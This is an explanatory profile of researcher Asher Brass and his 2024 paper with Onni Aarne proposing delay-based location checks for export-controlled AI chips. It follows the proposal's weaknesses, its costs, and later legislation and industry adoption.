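# Asher Brass: from cybersecurity to research on AI chip location and export controls

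## Who is Asher Brass, and how did he come to work on AI chips?

Asher Brass is an AI policy researcher whose best-known work is *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which he wrote with Onni Aarne. The paper proposes checking where a chip is after its maker has sold it, by timing how fast the chip answers messages from servers in known places. Brass wrote it at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that advises governments and companies on advanced AI. Before that, he worked in Israeli intelligence and then on securing hospital equipment. IAPS lists one other paper under his name, about what AI developers should report to governments and others on the dangers of their newest systems.

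The location paper is about a practical problem with export controls. The United States bans or requires a license for the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, but US officials have few ways of finding out where a chip went once it has left the seller.

### From intelligence to hospital networks

Most public information about Brass's career comes from IAPS's *Asher Brass*, an undated four-sentence staff biography. He served as a cybersecurity officer in Unit 8200, the arm of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate that does signals intelligence and cyber work. He was also a Senior Technological Researcher at the Israeli Prime Minister's Office. His last job before IAPS was heading the Cyber Analysis Team at Cynerio, a start-up that protects medical devices from hackers. He has a bachelor's degree in politics and international relations from the Open University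 of Israel.

IAPS gives no years for any of this and does not describe the government work. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, has a profile titled *Asher Brass* that lists the same employers in the order Unit 8200, Prime Minister's Office, Cynerio. The profile also gives other job titles and two dates for the degree, but no other public source seems to confirm them.

Brass's earlier career included Cynerio, a company that helps hospitals secure their medical devices. Hospitals run large numbers of scanners, pumps and monitors that exchange data over the hospital's network. Many of these machines run old software, and their owners often cannot install ordinary security programs on them. Cynerio claims that over 53% of medical devices carry critical risks, a figure to treat with some caution because the company sells protection against them. Its product uses the contents of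 the messages that devices already send to identify each device and what it is doing, then ranks the weaknesses it finds so that the hospital knows which to fix first. Brass was already working on chips by July 2025, when Law (2025) reported in *Axonius buys Cynerio in $100m deal targeting medical device cybersecurity* that Axonius, a larger US security firm, had bought Cynerio for $100 million in cash and stock.

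It is unclear when Brass joined IAPS, but the location paper shows that he was there by 2024. A draft of *Compute Policy*, the web page of IAPS's chip team, still contains filler Latin and apparently dates from mid-2025. It lists Brass as a researcher and "an expert on location verification", alongside Aarne, whom IAPS then listed as a consultant. The finished page, which must be later than 13 January 2026 because it refers to a rule from that day, lists Aarne as research lead and does not include Brass among the eight people shown.

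Brass's absence from the eight names under "Featured Experts" does not necessarily mean he has left, since a selection can omit current colleagues. His undated biography describes him, in the present tense, as a researcher on the compute governance team.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026), a 159-page report on AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks by themselves, was released by IAPS researchers in March 2026 and lists "Asher Brass Gershovich" last among its seven authors. This is very probably the same man, given the two shared names, the institute and the subject, but no published author note seems to connect the two forms of the name. Even if it is him, he may have left IAPS before such a long report was released. It is safest to say that Brass was on the staff in 2025 and that his position in December 2026 is not on public record.

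Brass does not seem to have given any public account of why he moved from hospital security to AI policy.

### The institute and its money

*Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an announcement from around the start of 2024, gave IAPS's mission as reducing the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. Its three teams at the time worked on AI regulation in the US, on international governance and China, and on compute governance. Compute means computing power, and compute governance means influencing how AI develops by regulating or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. IAPS called this a "fledgling field" and wanted to establish it more firmly. In the near term, the compute team aimed to understand the effects of existing US export controls on chips and to find out which changes to the controls or their enforcement would be feasible and worth making.

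That agenda closely matches the paper that Brass and Aarne wrote. Nobody has said whether the institute hired him for the topic or he found it after he joined. Enforcement has remained central to the team's work. The team now calls itself Compute Policy and lists technical mechanisms for enforcing export controls as its first focus. Two of the people on its page previously worked at the US government bureau that administers those controls.

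The institute's description of itself has changed slightly over the same period. Its current statement of what it does, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, puts national security and geopolitics alongside the risks of AI, and names Congress, the executive branch and industry among the people IAPS wants to reach. The statement also argues that there are gaps in the export rules for advanced chips and in how the government enforces them. IAPS is therefore a participant in the debate over chip controls, and it wants the controls to work better.

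IAPS is legally part of Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank in California that handles its operations and whose board oversees it. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations and is funded by philanthropic grants and individual donations. The easiest grants to trace came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on AI risk. It recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs, apparently in January 2024, and another $828,049 for the same purposes in April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The funder has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and FAR.AI, another organisation it supports, lists it under that name in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

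These arrangements keep chip makers from paying for research on whether they should build tracking features, which might lose them sales. The institute's funding is still not neutral, because a good part of its early budget came from a donor that already took the risks of advanced AI seriously. Open Philanthropy filed both grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

### AI chips and the rules for exporting them

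An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for drawing images). Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs, and nearly all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU can do thousands of the individual calculations at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of these chips together and run them for weeks or months.

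Chips interest governments that want some influence over AI because the best ones come from a handful of companies and have to be physically shipped, while people can copy software and ideas across borders for free. IAPS compares computing power with oil and steel production capacity in earlier periods, as a resource that a country's strength partly depends on. The comparison with oil is useful only up to a point, because a chip isn't used up like oil. It keeps working for years wherever it is, so who holds it matters long after the sale.

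Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries and buyers, or require a licence for it. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for AI chips, including the technical thresholds, decides on licence applications, and investigates violations. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, saying they could help China modernise its military, including its nuclear weapons programme, and extend surveillance of its own people. The rules are based on a chip's technical capabilities, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by renaming a chip, but it can design a slower one that stays under the limit, as Nvidia did.

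The controls have always been more complicated than a ban on one country, and they keep changing. On 13 January 2026, for instance, BIS issued a new policy for licensing exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Whether a chip is allowed in a given place depends on the model, the country, the buyer and the date. An investigator who knows that a chip is in Shanghai therefore also needs a record of where that particular chip is supposed to be.

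BIS has too little of both because the controls apply at the moment of export. A company that wants a licence tells BIS who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the goods, and many sales to permitted countries have needed no licence. After the export, BIS relies mostly on paperwork. For example, a server maker might legally sell a hundred machines, each with eight GPUs, to a data-centre company abroad. The invoice is in order, the buyer is real, and the machines arrive. A month later, the buyer resells them to a trading firm, which sends them to China under a different description. The server maker may never find out. BIS can send an officer to check, but the officer has to know which building to visit, get inside, and count the machines by hand, and a smuggler who expects the visit can put something else in the racks. The chips themselves have no feature that alerts BIS when they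 are moved.

Diversion means moving a legally sold chip on to a country or buyer that isn't allowed to have it. Smuggling is the deliberate form. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A Chinese company can also use chips without diverting them, by renting time on them over the internet from a foreign data centre. The chips stay at their recorded location, so a location check would find nothing wrong. IAPS treats this remote access as a separate policy problem.

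### What carries over from hospital security

Someone who has worked in hospital security would find much in the 2024 paper familiar. Brass does not appear to have made this comparison himself, and it is not evidence of why he changed fields.

The clearest overlap is in identifying devices. A hospital cannot protect machines it does not know it has, and Cynerio's *Request a Demo* describes listing thousands, often tens of thousands, of them by hand as impossible. Its software finds and identifies them over the network. A regulator tracking chips in many countries has a similar problem, except that no single network connects them all. Identity matters even more here, because a quick reply shows where a chip is only if that chip sent it. If any computer could answer, a smuggler would leave a cheap one in the approved data centre and ship the real chips abroad. The chip therefore has to prove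 its identity, which in practice means holding a secret key that nobody can copy out of it.

Cynerio's tools and the location proposal both use network traffic. The tools passively monitor it and inspect the contents of messages. Under the proposal, a trusted server, which the paper calls a landmark, sends messages to the chip and mainly measures how long it takes to reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. The server doesn't need to see what the chip is computing, which helps address the privacy objection customers were bound to raise.

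The hospital comparison is less apt when it comes to the threat model, a security term for a statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. A hospital that buys protection for its scanners wants it to work, so it will let the analyst onto the network and report anything odd, and the attacker is usually somebody outside. With a diverted chip, the attacker is the person who holds it. That person has the hardware in hand, can open the case, controls the network cable that carries the timed messages, and may have a government's money to spend on defeating the check.

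## How did Brass and Aarne propose to check where a chip is?

Brass and Aarne published *Location Verification for AI Chips* in May 2024 as an introduction to the subject. In 37 pages, they survey the ways of locating a device, choose one that times a chip's replies, list how a determined owner could cheat it, and sketch what a working system would need. They did not test the method on an AI chip. Their main conclusion is that it would be fairly cheap, would probably need only new software, and would be accurate enough to help enforce export controls.

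Brass and Aarne divide the work into two problems. In the "General Geolocation Problem", a regulator wants to find any chip anywhere, without knowing beforehand where it might be. That would let the regulator trace stolen chips or spot a large cluster that somebody might be using to train a model. In the "Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem", the regulator only wants to know that a chip is not in a restricted country. A chip in Japan passes whether it is in central Tokyo or fifty kilometres outside. They think the narrower check is "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible", while the general one still needs research. Several of the weaknesses they list affect the narrower check much less.

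### Three ways to find a device

Brass and Aarne sort the existing methods into three families, and the one they prefer is by far the least precise.

| Method | Usual precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The device reports its own position, as with GPS | About 3 to 100 m | Fake satellite signals; poor reception inside data centres |
| Nearby networks, such as cell towers, wifi or internet addresses | About 50 to 500 m in most cities | False network data; the chip usually needs an antenna |
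| Message delay | About 10 to 1,000 km | Altered delays; needs a network of trusted servers |

A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals. The encrypted signals are for military use, and the civilian ones are unencrypted, so an ordinary receiver cannot distinguish a real signal from an imitation. Brass and Aarne cite one team that produced working imitation signals for about $200, and another that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. Receivers that resist imitation signals typically need extra antennas or other parts that would be hard to fit on an AI chip.

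The network methods have a similar problem. A phone company can locate a phone by checking which cell towers it can reach, and a website can guess a visitor's city from their IP address. Both methods depend on public systems that people have long abused, and a user can make traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

These methods work well enough when the device's owner isn't trying to hide it, but a smuggler controls the chip's surroundings and can feed it false signals. The delay-based method relies much less on those surroundings. The owner can easily make a message arrive late, but making it arrive early is hard, and no message can travel faster than light. Brass and Aarne accept lower precision because this method is harder to fool. For the narrower check, they need to tell one country from another, so an error of a few hundred kilometres is often tolerable.

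### How the timing works

The chip first proves its identity to the landmark, a trusted server. The landmark sends a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key that its maker installed. The landmark then checks the answer against its record for that chip. Brass and Aarne say that Nvidia's and AMD's existing chips have security processors that could probably do this after an update to their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware.

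The method only works if the key stays secret. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an owner who could read the key could load it onto another chip in an approved place and have that chip answer instead. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access may be able to extract such keys. Brass and Aarne assume that the key is secure and leave the hardware security to other research.

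The second step is to time the message. In the basic version, the chip stamps its message with the current time, so it needs an accurate clock that its owner can't reset. If that proves too difficult, Brass and Aarne suggest relying on the landmark's clock. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how the server would send the message, wait for the signed reply, and measure the round trip. Half of the round-trip time serves as the one-way time. This is safe even if the message goes out by one route and comes back by another, because the two legs together have to cover the distance at least twice.

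The last step turns time into distance. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200,000 km per second. That is 200 km per millisecond, so

D = T × 200

where T is the one-way time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance, in kilometres, between the chip and the landmark. If a reply takes 3 ms one way, the chip is within 600 km. It could also be next door on a slow connection.

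Slow connections are common because internet traffic follows the routes that network operators have agreed on. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before it crosses the Atlantic. It would travel 11,050 km, although Moscow and New York are only about 7,500 km apart. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times further away. Under the formula, a 356 ms round trip means the two places could be up to 35,600 km apart. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement doesn't rule out any location.

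To find a chip, and not only rule places out, a regulator has to combine several landmarks. Each landmark gives a circle that the chip must be inside, so the chip is somewhere in the area where the circles overlap. Landmarks can also time messages between themselves to measure how delay relates to distance in their region, which helps shrink the circles. The best published method that Brass and Aarne cite has a median error below 10 km, but that result came with excellent landmark coverage and no attempts at deception. Most of this research comes from cloud computing, where the worry was that a storage company, which has far less reason to cheat than a chip smuggler, might quietly move a customer's files to a cheaper country.

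For extra safety, the regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. But this would widen every circle by half, and many chips that are where they should be would no longer pass. After a moderate amount of experimenting with real message times, Brass and Aarne guessed that these false alarms might occur in more than half of cases. They gave no such figure for the fibre speed.

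### The Osaka example

In the paper's worked example, a Japanese company buys an export-controlled chip. In one version the company installs the chip in central Tokyo, and in the other it resells it to a restricted Chinese company, which runs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. Both cases are hypothetical, but the message delays are real and come from WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics*, a public table of delays between one company's servers in different cities. Each delay is an average over 30 messages.

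The one-way time from Tokyo to Osaka is 4.665 ms, which multiplied by 200 gives 933 km. Brass and Aarne draw a circle of that radius around Osaka, find that it does not reach China, and conclude that the chip is not in China. The time from Shanghai is 24.24 ms, which gives 4,848 km. That circle covers much of China, so the chip fails the check and the regulator has a reason to investigate. The failure does not prove that the chip is in China, because a chip in Tokyo on a very bad connection would get the same result.

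The case study prints the first calculation as 4.665 × 200,000, which multiplies milliseconds by kilometres per second without converting the units. Taken literally, this would allow the chip to be up to 933,000 km away. The answer of 933 km is correct, as is the general formula earlier in the paper.

The margin in the Tokyo case is thinner than the paper's map might suggest. The closest part of China to Osaka is the far north-east, around the village of Fangchuan, where the Chinese, Russian and North Korean borders meet. Going by the coordinates, Fangchuan is about 960 km from the centre of Osaka, compared with about 1,360 km for Shanghai, so the check rules out China by about 27 km, or 0.14 ms. A slightly busier network that day would have left an honest owner under suspicion. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same reply gives a radius of 1,400 km, and the circle includes Shanghai.

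Russia is also a restricted country, and the 933 km circle just reaches it. Cape Povorotny, on Russia's Pacific coast, is about 913 km from Osaka. Brass and Aarne mention only North Korea as another place inside the circle, and they dismiss it because its poor connections to the outside world make such a quick reply very unlikely. The same may well be true of a remote Russian headland, but a quick reply from there would still be physically possible, whereas one from China would not.

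These problems don't make the method unworkable. The example deliberately leaves out a landmark in Tokyo, and one in the same city as the chip might get a reply within a millisecond, which would put the chip within 200 km. The example also uses average times, although the fastest reply gives the tightest limit. For this reason, a later technical note that builds on the paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, uses the fastest of about twenty replies. A chip in Shanghai on an ordinary connection took five times as long to reply as the one in Tokyo, so a careless smuggler would fail the check by a wide margin.

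The example shows why the number of landmarks depends so much on geography. A landmark is useful when the nearest restricted territory is farther away than the timing allows the chip to be. Brass and Aarne think a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe, they would want roughly one for each major city or subregion. The hardest places are near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need an answer within about half a millisecond each way to tell the two apart.

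### Who might cheat, and how

Brass and Aarne borrow three classes of adversary from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne co-wrote. "Minimally adversarial" owners, such as American technology companies, spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. "Covertly adversarial" owners, such as international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, will spend substantial sums but still don't want to be caught. "Openly adversarial" owners, such as a rogue state or its intelligence agency, will spend a great deal and don't care who finds out. GPS might be good enough for the first class. Export controls mostly have to deal with the other two, and Brass and Aarne concede that even the best delay-based methods will not always locate chips held by these owners.

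The easiest way to interfere is to add delay. This is a serious weakness in the general problem, because longer times produce larger circles and a less precise location. If the owner delays some landmarks' messages more than others, the estimate can move to the wrong place. Brass and Aarne cite experiments from 2010 in which attackers shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

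In the narrower problem, a smuggler gains nothing by delaying a reply. The paper proposes a strict time limit, after which the regulator stops assuming that the chip is in a permitted country. O'Gara and colleagues agree, and worry more about replies that arrive too quickly. However, the regulator can't tell an honest owner with a poor connection from a smuggler who is stalling.

A quicker reply makes the chip look closer. Brass and Aarne's main concern is dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease for its private use. Messages travel faster on a private line because they avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne think adversarial owners, whether covert or open, could get access to such lines without much difficulty, and they complain that most earlier research assumed nobody would.

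The effect of a private line depends on which calculation the regulator uses. Light in a leased fibre still travels at about 200 km per millisecond, so a private line alone cannot make a chip that is too far away pass under the simple formula. It could do so if the regulator shrinks the circles to allow for normal internet delays. That adjustment reduces false alarms, but it assumes the chip is on a normal connection. To defeat the simple formula, an owner would need to send the signal outside ordinary glass for much of the way, for instance by radio or laser. Brass and Aarne consider this plausible for a sophisticated adversary but much harder than using a private line, partly because converting the signal at each end takes time. Their fallback is to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which causes many false alarms.

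The third weakness is that the landmarks are ordinary servers, which somebody could break into. In one experiment cited in the paper, manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Servers inside China would make the general method more precise, but Chinese agents could physically access them. The anti-smuggling check mostly avoids this problem because its landmarks can all be in permitted countries.

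Brass and Aarne's remaining defences would make cheating take more work. With a chip registry, a central record of who owns each chip and where it should be, the owner would have to fake a specific location. Someone running a chip in South Africa that is registered in Canada could add enough delay to make both countries possible, but such a vague result would be suspicious. A smuggler would do better to obtain chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of where he wants to use them, which would be difficult if he needs thousands. Extra landmarks near the expected location would also help, although they cost more and give attackers more targets.

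Brass and Aarne accept that some smugglers will still get through, and they compare the system to a spam filter, which misses the cleverest messages but is worth using because it stops the rest. This is a fair defence of an imperfect check, given how little information BIS has now, but the comparison is slightly too generous. A spammer who gets one message past a filter gains very little, while a smuggler who finds a reliable way to fake a location could use it for a whole data centre. Brass and Aarne respond that the smuggler would have to keep up the deception month after month without a mistake. They expect this to deter most covert adversaries, and to raise costs for the open ones and occasionally expose them. They offer no data on this because, in 2024, nobody had run such a system against smugglers.

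### Does it cost less than $1 million?

IAPS states in the paper's headline finding that the system would probably cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years. Brass and Aarne give the underlying figures in a footnote and call them "extremely tentative". They allow $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and another $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. They expect to need "several dozen" servers at most.

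With 36 servers, the set-up would cost $54,000 to $108,000, and running it would cost $72,000 to $234,000 a year. The total over three years would be $270,000 to $810,000, so the claim holds. Over five years it would be $414,000 to about $1.28 million, and the claim holds only if prices stay below the upper part of the range. With 48 servers at the highest prices, the money would run out before the end of the third year.

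So the claim is reasonable as a price for the servers, but much less convincing as a price for the whole system. The footnote does not appear to include the cost of writing and testing the chip software, designing the cryptography, or investigating chips that fail the check. With thousands of chips and a high rate of false alarms, the investigators could easily cost more than the servers. IAPS itself later gave a much higher estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even that is small next to the value of the chips. The low price was still persuasive, and CNAS repeated the $1 million figure in December 2024.

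### Who would run it?

Brass and Aarne name chip makers and government agencies such as BIS as candidates to do the checking, but do not say which should do it. A chip maker already has the technical access and a relationship with the customer, but it would be policing its own buyers. An agency has the legal authority, but foreign customers may be less willing to let the US government contact their machines.

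Brass and Aarne say their method would not allow "any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring". The chip's owner claims roughly where the chip is, and the landmarks only confirm the claim, which is an advantage over GPS tracking. Whether the owner could refuse would depend on the law or the terms of sale. The paper also discusses "region locking", in which a chip slows down or stops working if it can't verify its location. A network fault could then shut down a lawful business, and whoever sets the time limit for verification would have considerable power over other people's computers.

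Brass and Aarne ask what oversight would keep such a system from infringing on personal or civil liberties, and whether American or international law might be an obstacle. They suggest looking at earlier attempts to track nuclear materials and firearms. They leave these questions unanswered, along with some basic engineering questions, including where the keys should be, how chip and landmark should authenticate each other, exactly how many landmarks the system needs, and whether anyone could detect the use of dark fibre.

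## What has become of the proposal since 2024?

Since 2024, the idea of checking where AI chips are has gone from a think-tank paper to a bill that Congress may soon pass, and to software that Nvidia has begun to require from some customers. It is hard to tell how much the 2024 paper contributed. CNAS repeated the paper's cost estimate, and a later technical note cites the paper as a starting point. The bill cites no research, as is normal for bills. One version mentions a "trusted landmark server", which resembles Brass and Aarne's wording, but researchers who locate computers over the internet had already used the word "landmark" for years.

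### A more detailed design

The technical note fills in some of the engineering that Brass and Aarne left open. It is unsigned and undated, though it must be later than 11 December 2024, the date of a CNAS paper in its footnotes. The writers interviewed seven professors, including Ari Juels of Cornell and Katharina Kohls of Ruhr University Bochum, and made clear that none of the seven wrote it. Their design has seven steps:

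1. The operator rents landmark servers, mainly in countries that legally import many AI chips, with extra ones near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time messages to each other to learn how delay relates to distance in their region.
3. The chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmarks, since firewalls normally block such messages.
4. The chip proves its identity with a certificate that its maker installed, and connects to one landmark.
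5. That landmark passes the chip's address to others near the chip's claimed location, and each of them times several replies.
6. The landmarks turn the times into distances and combine them into a region where the chip probably is.
7. The operator repeats the measurements over hours or days, and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The fourth step is hard because most GPUs can't run the check themselves, so the ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server has to do it. The CPU must pass on only messages that the GPU has signed, because a CPU that could copy the GPU's key could respond in the GPU's place from anywhere. Newer products that put the CPU and GPU close together reduce this risk.

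The second step, calibration, shrinks the circles to fit normal internet delays, which smugglers with private lines could exploit. The operator fits a curve to the landmarks' measurements so that about 95% of the real distances fall below it, and uses that curve as the maximum distance for each delay. If ordinary traffic in some region rarely covers more than 100 km per millisecond, a reply that takes 7.5 ms one way would put the chip within 750 km, whereas Brass and Aarne's basic formula would allow 1,500 km. But a smuggler with a straight private line could run the chip 1,500 km away and still reply in 7.5 ms. The writers accept that private lines and satellite links make this possible in theory. They expect the expense to deter most smugglers, and extra checks, such as tracing the messages' route, to catch some of the others.

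Their accuracy figures come from earlier academic experiments, which did not involve AI chips. In one from 2022, researchers using 80 landmarks in Europe located machines with a median error below 100 km. Another team reached similar precision in the US with 450 landmarks. That is accurate enough for most of Japan or Australia, but up to half of the estimates could be off by more than the median, which would be a problem in a border city like Gdansk. Both experiments used more landmarks for one region than the "several dozen" that Brass and Aarne budgeted for in total. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many landmarks the anti-smuggling check needs.

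None of this helps if somebody steals the chip's key. Tee and Happel propose to identify each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead. Chips of the same model leave the factory with tiny physical differences, which a smuggler can't copy onto another chip as he could a key. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. This is a promising start, but 100% was the best result, and telling a few chips apart is much easier than telling hundreds of thousands apart. A working system would also have to recognise a chip after years of wear and stop its owner from replaying a recorded fingerprint.

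### How much smuggling is there?

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, or about 225,000 a year. That is well above the CNAS median but within its range, and the difference could come from the method as easily as from a real increase. Both estimates count chips, which is a rough guide to computing power because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one.

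The width of the CNAS range is probably the best argument for some kind of location check, because even people who study smuggling closely could not say whether it was a nuisance or a major source of China's computing power. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China.

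### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, Illinois Democrat Bill Foster co-led it and Tom Cotton led a companion bill in the Senate.

The *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025), as first drafted, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Later drafts loosened these requirements. A July 2025 draft in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives treated on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to timed messages, and another House draft from late August extended the deadline to one year.

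The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry, which may explain some of the changes.

The latest public text seems to be Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June and apparently meant for the annual defence bill. It differs a good deal from the text he first introduced.

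| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way of checking whether they have gone to a restricted country |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
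| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive the rules, partly to protect US competitiveness |

Under the June text, timed messages through a landmark are only one way to comply. The others are periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, and any other method that satisfies Commerce. Attestations must come from a company headquartered in the US, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and companies, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might never have to use timed messages, even if a local competitor had to use them every day.

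The bill is closer to Brass and Aarne's proposal in aim than in method. A check would only have to show whether a chip had gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce adds. This is essentially the smuggling problem they addressed. The June text also rules out any mandate for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, which suits a method they thought would probably need only new software. It would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, much like the chip registry they discussed.

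The effect would depend heavily on how much Commerce wanted to do. It would have 210 days to tell Congress which methods it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to finish them. The March version, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would have required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". In June, that became "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations, so the department could apparently require little if it recommended little.

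The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July 2026 the Senate was set to include it along with two other bills on China. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

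Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last important holdout. He first backed the measures on 3 December, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Faisal reported on 4 December that the full package might come out within days. Congress had not yet published a final text or held a final vote. Faisal describes the bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies will still be able to choose their method.

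Passage looked likely but not certain. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. That figure is not specific to the Chip Security Act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants the military spending that comes with it.

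### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, however, seems to have told Foster privately that the tracking requirements were technically doable. MIT Technology Review reported this in November 2026, according to a summary by Newsroom America. As the bill's co-lead, Foster has an interest in the story, and Nvidia can't speak for every chip maker. But it sells the chips that smugglers most want, so its view on feasibility matters more than most.

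In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets data-centre operators see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition, and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. The code is open source, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses data from the server and the delay in its communications to check whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This sounds a lot like the method Brass and Aarne proposed, but Nvidia's announcement of the tracking requirement for cloud providers does not mention them.

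Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Bloomberg reported early that month that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The announcement came three days before Huang's Senate hearing, during a national-security scandal about him, so it is hard to tell whether Nvidia had changed its mind or was trying to limit the damage from the scandal.

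As announced, the requirement applies to cloud companies but not to trading firms that buy servers to resell them. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of chip models, or a penalty for companies that refuse.

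The technology also has gaps. Voltgrid News reports, at third hand, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timed messages can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is enough to tell Japan from China but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on apparently work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That would leave out older models such as the H100, which are still worth smuggling. Brass and Aarne had hoped that a firmware update would be enough to bring existing chips into the system.

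The software can't detect remote access either. In November 2026, BIS tried to limit that separately by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### Security, privacy and trade

Nvidia's public slogan against the bill was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law makes the security objection more fully in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. It compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that had a built-in way for the US government to decrypt calls and was used in only one commercial phone.

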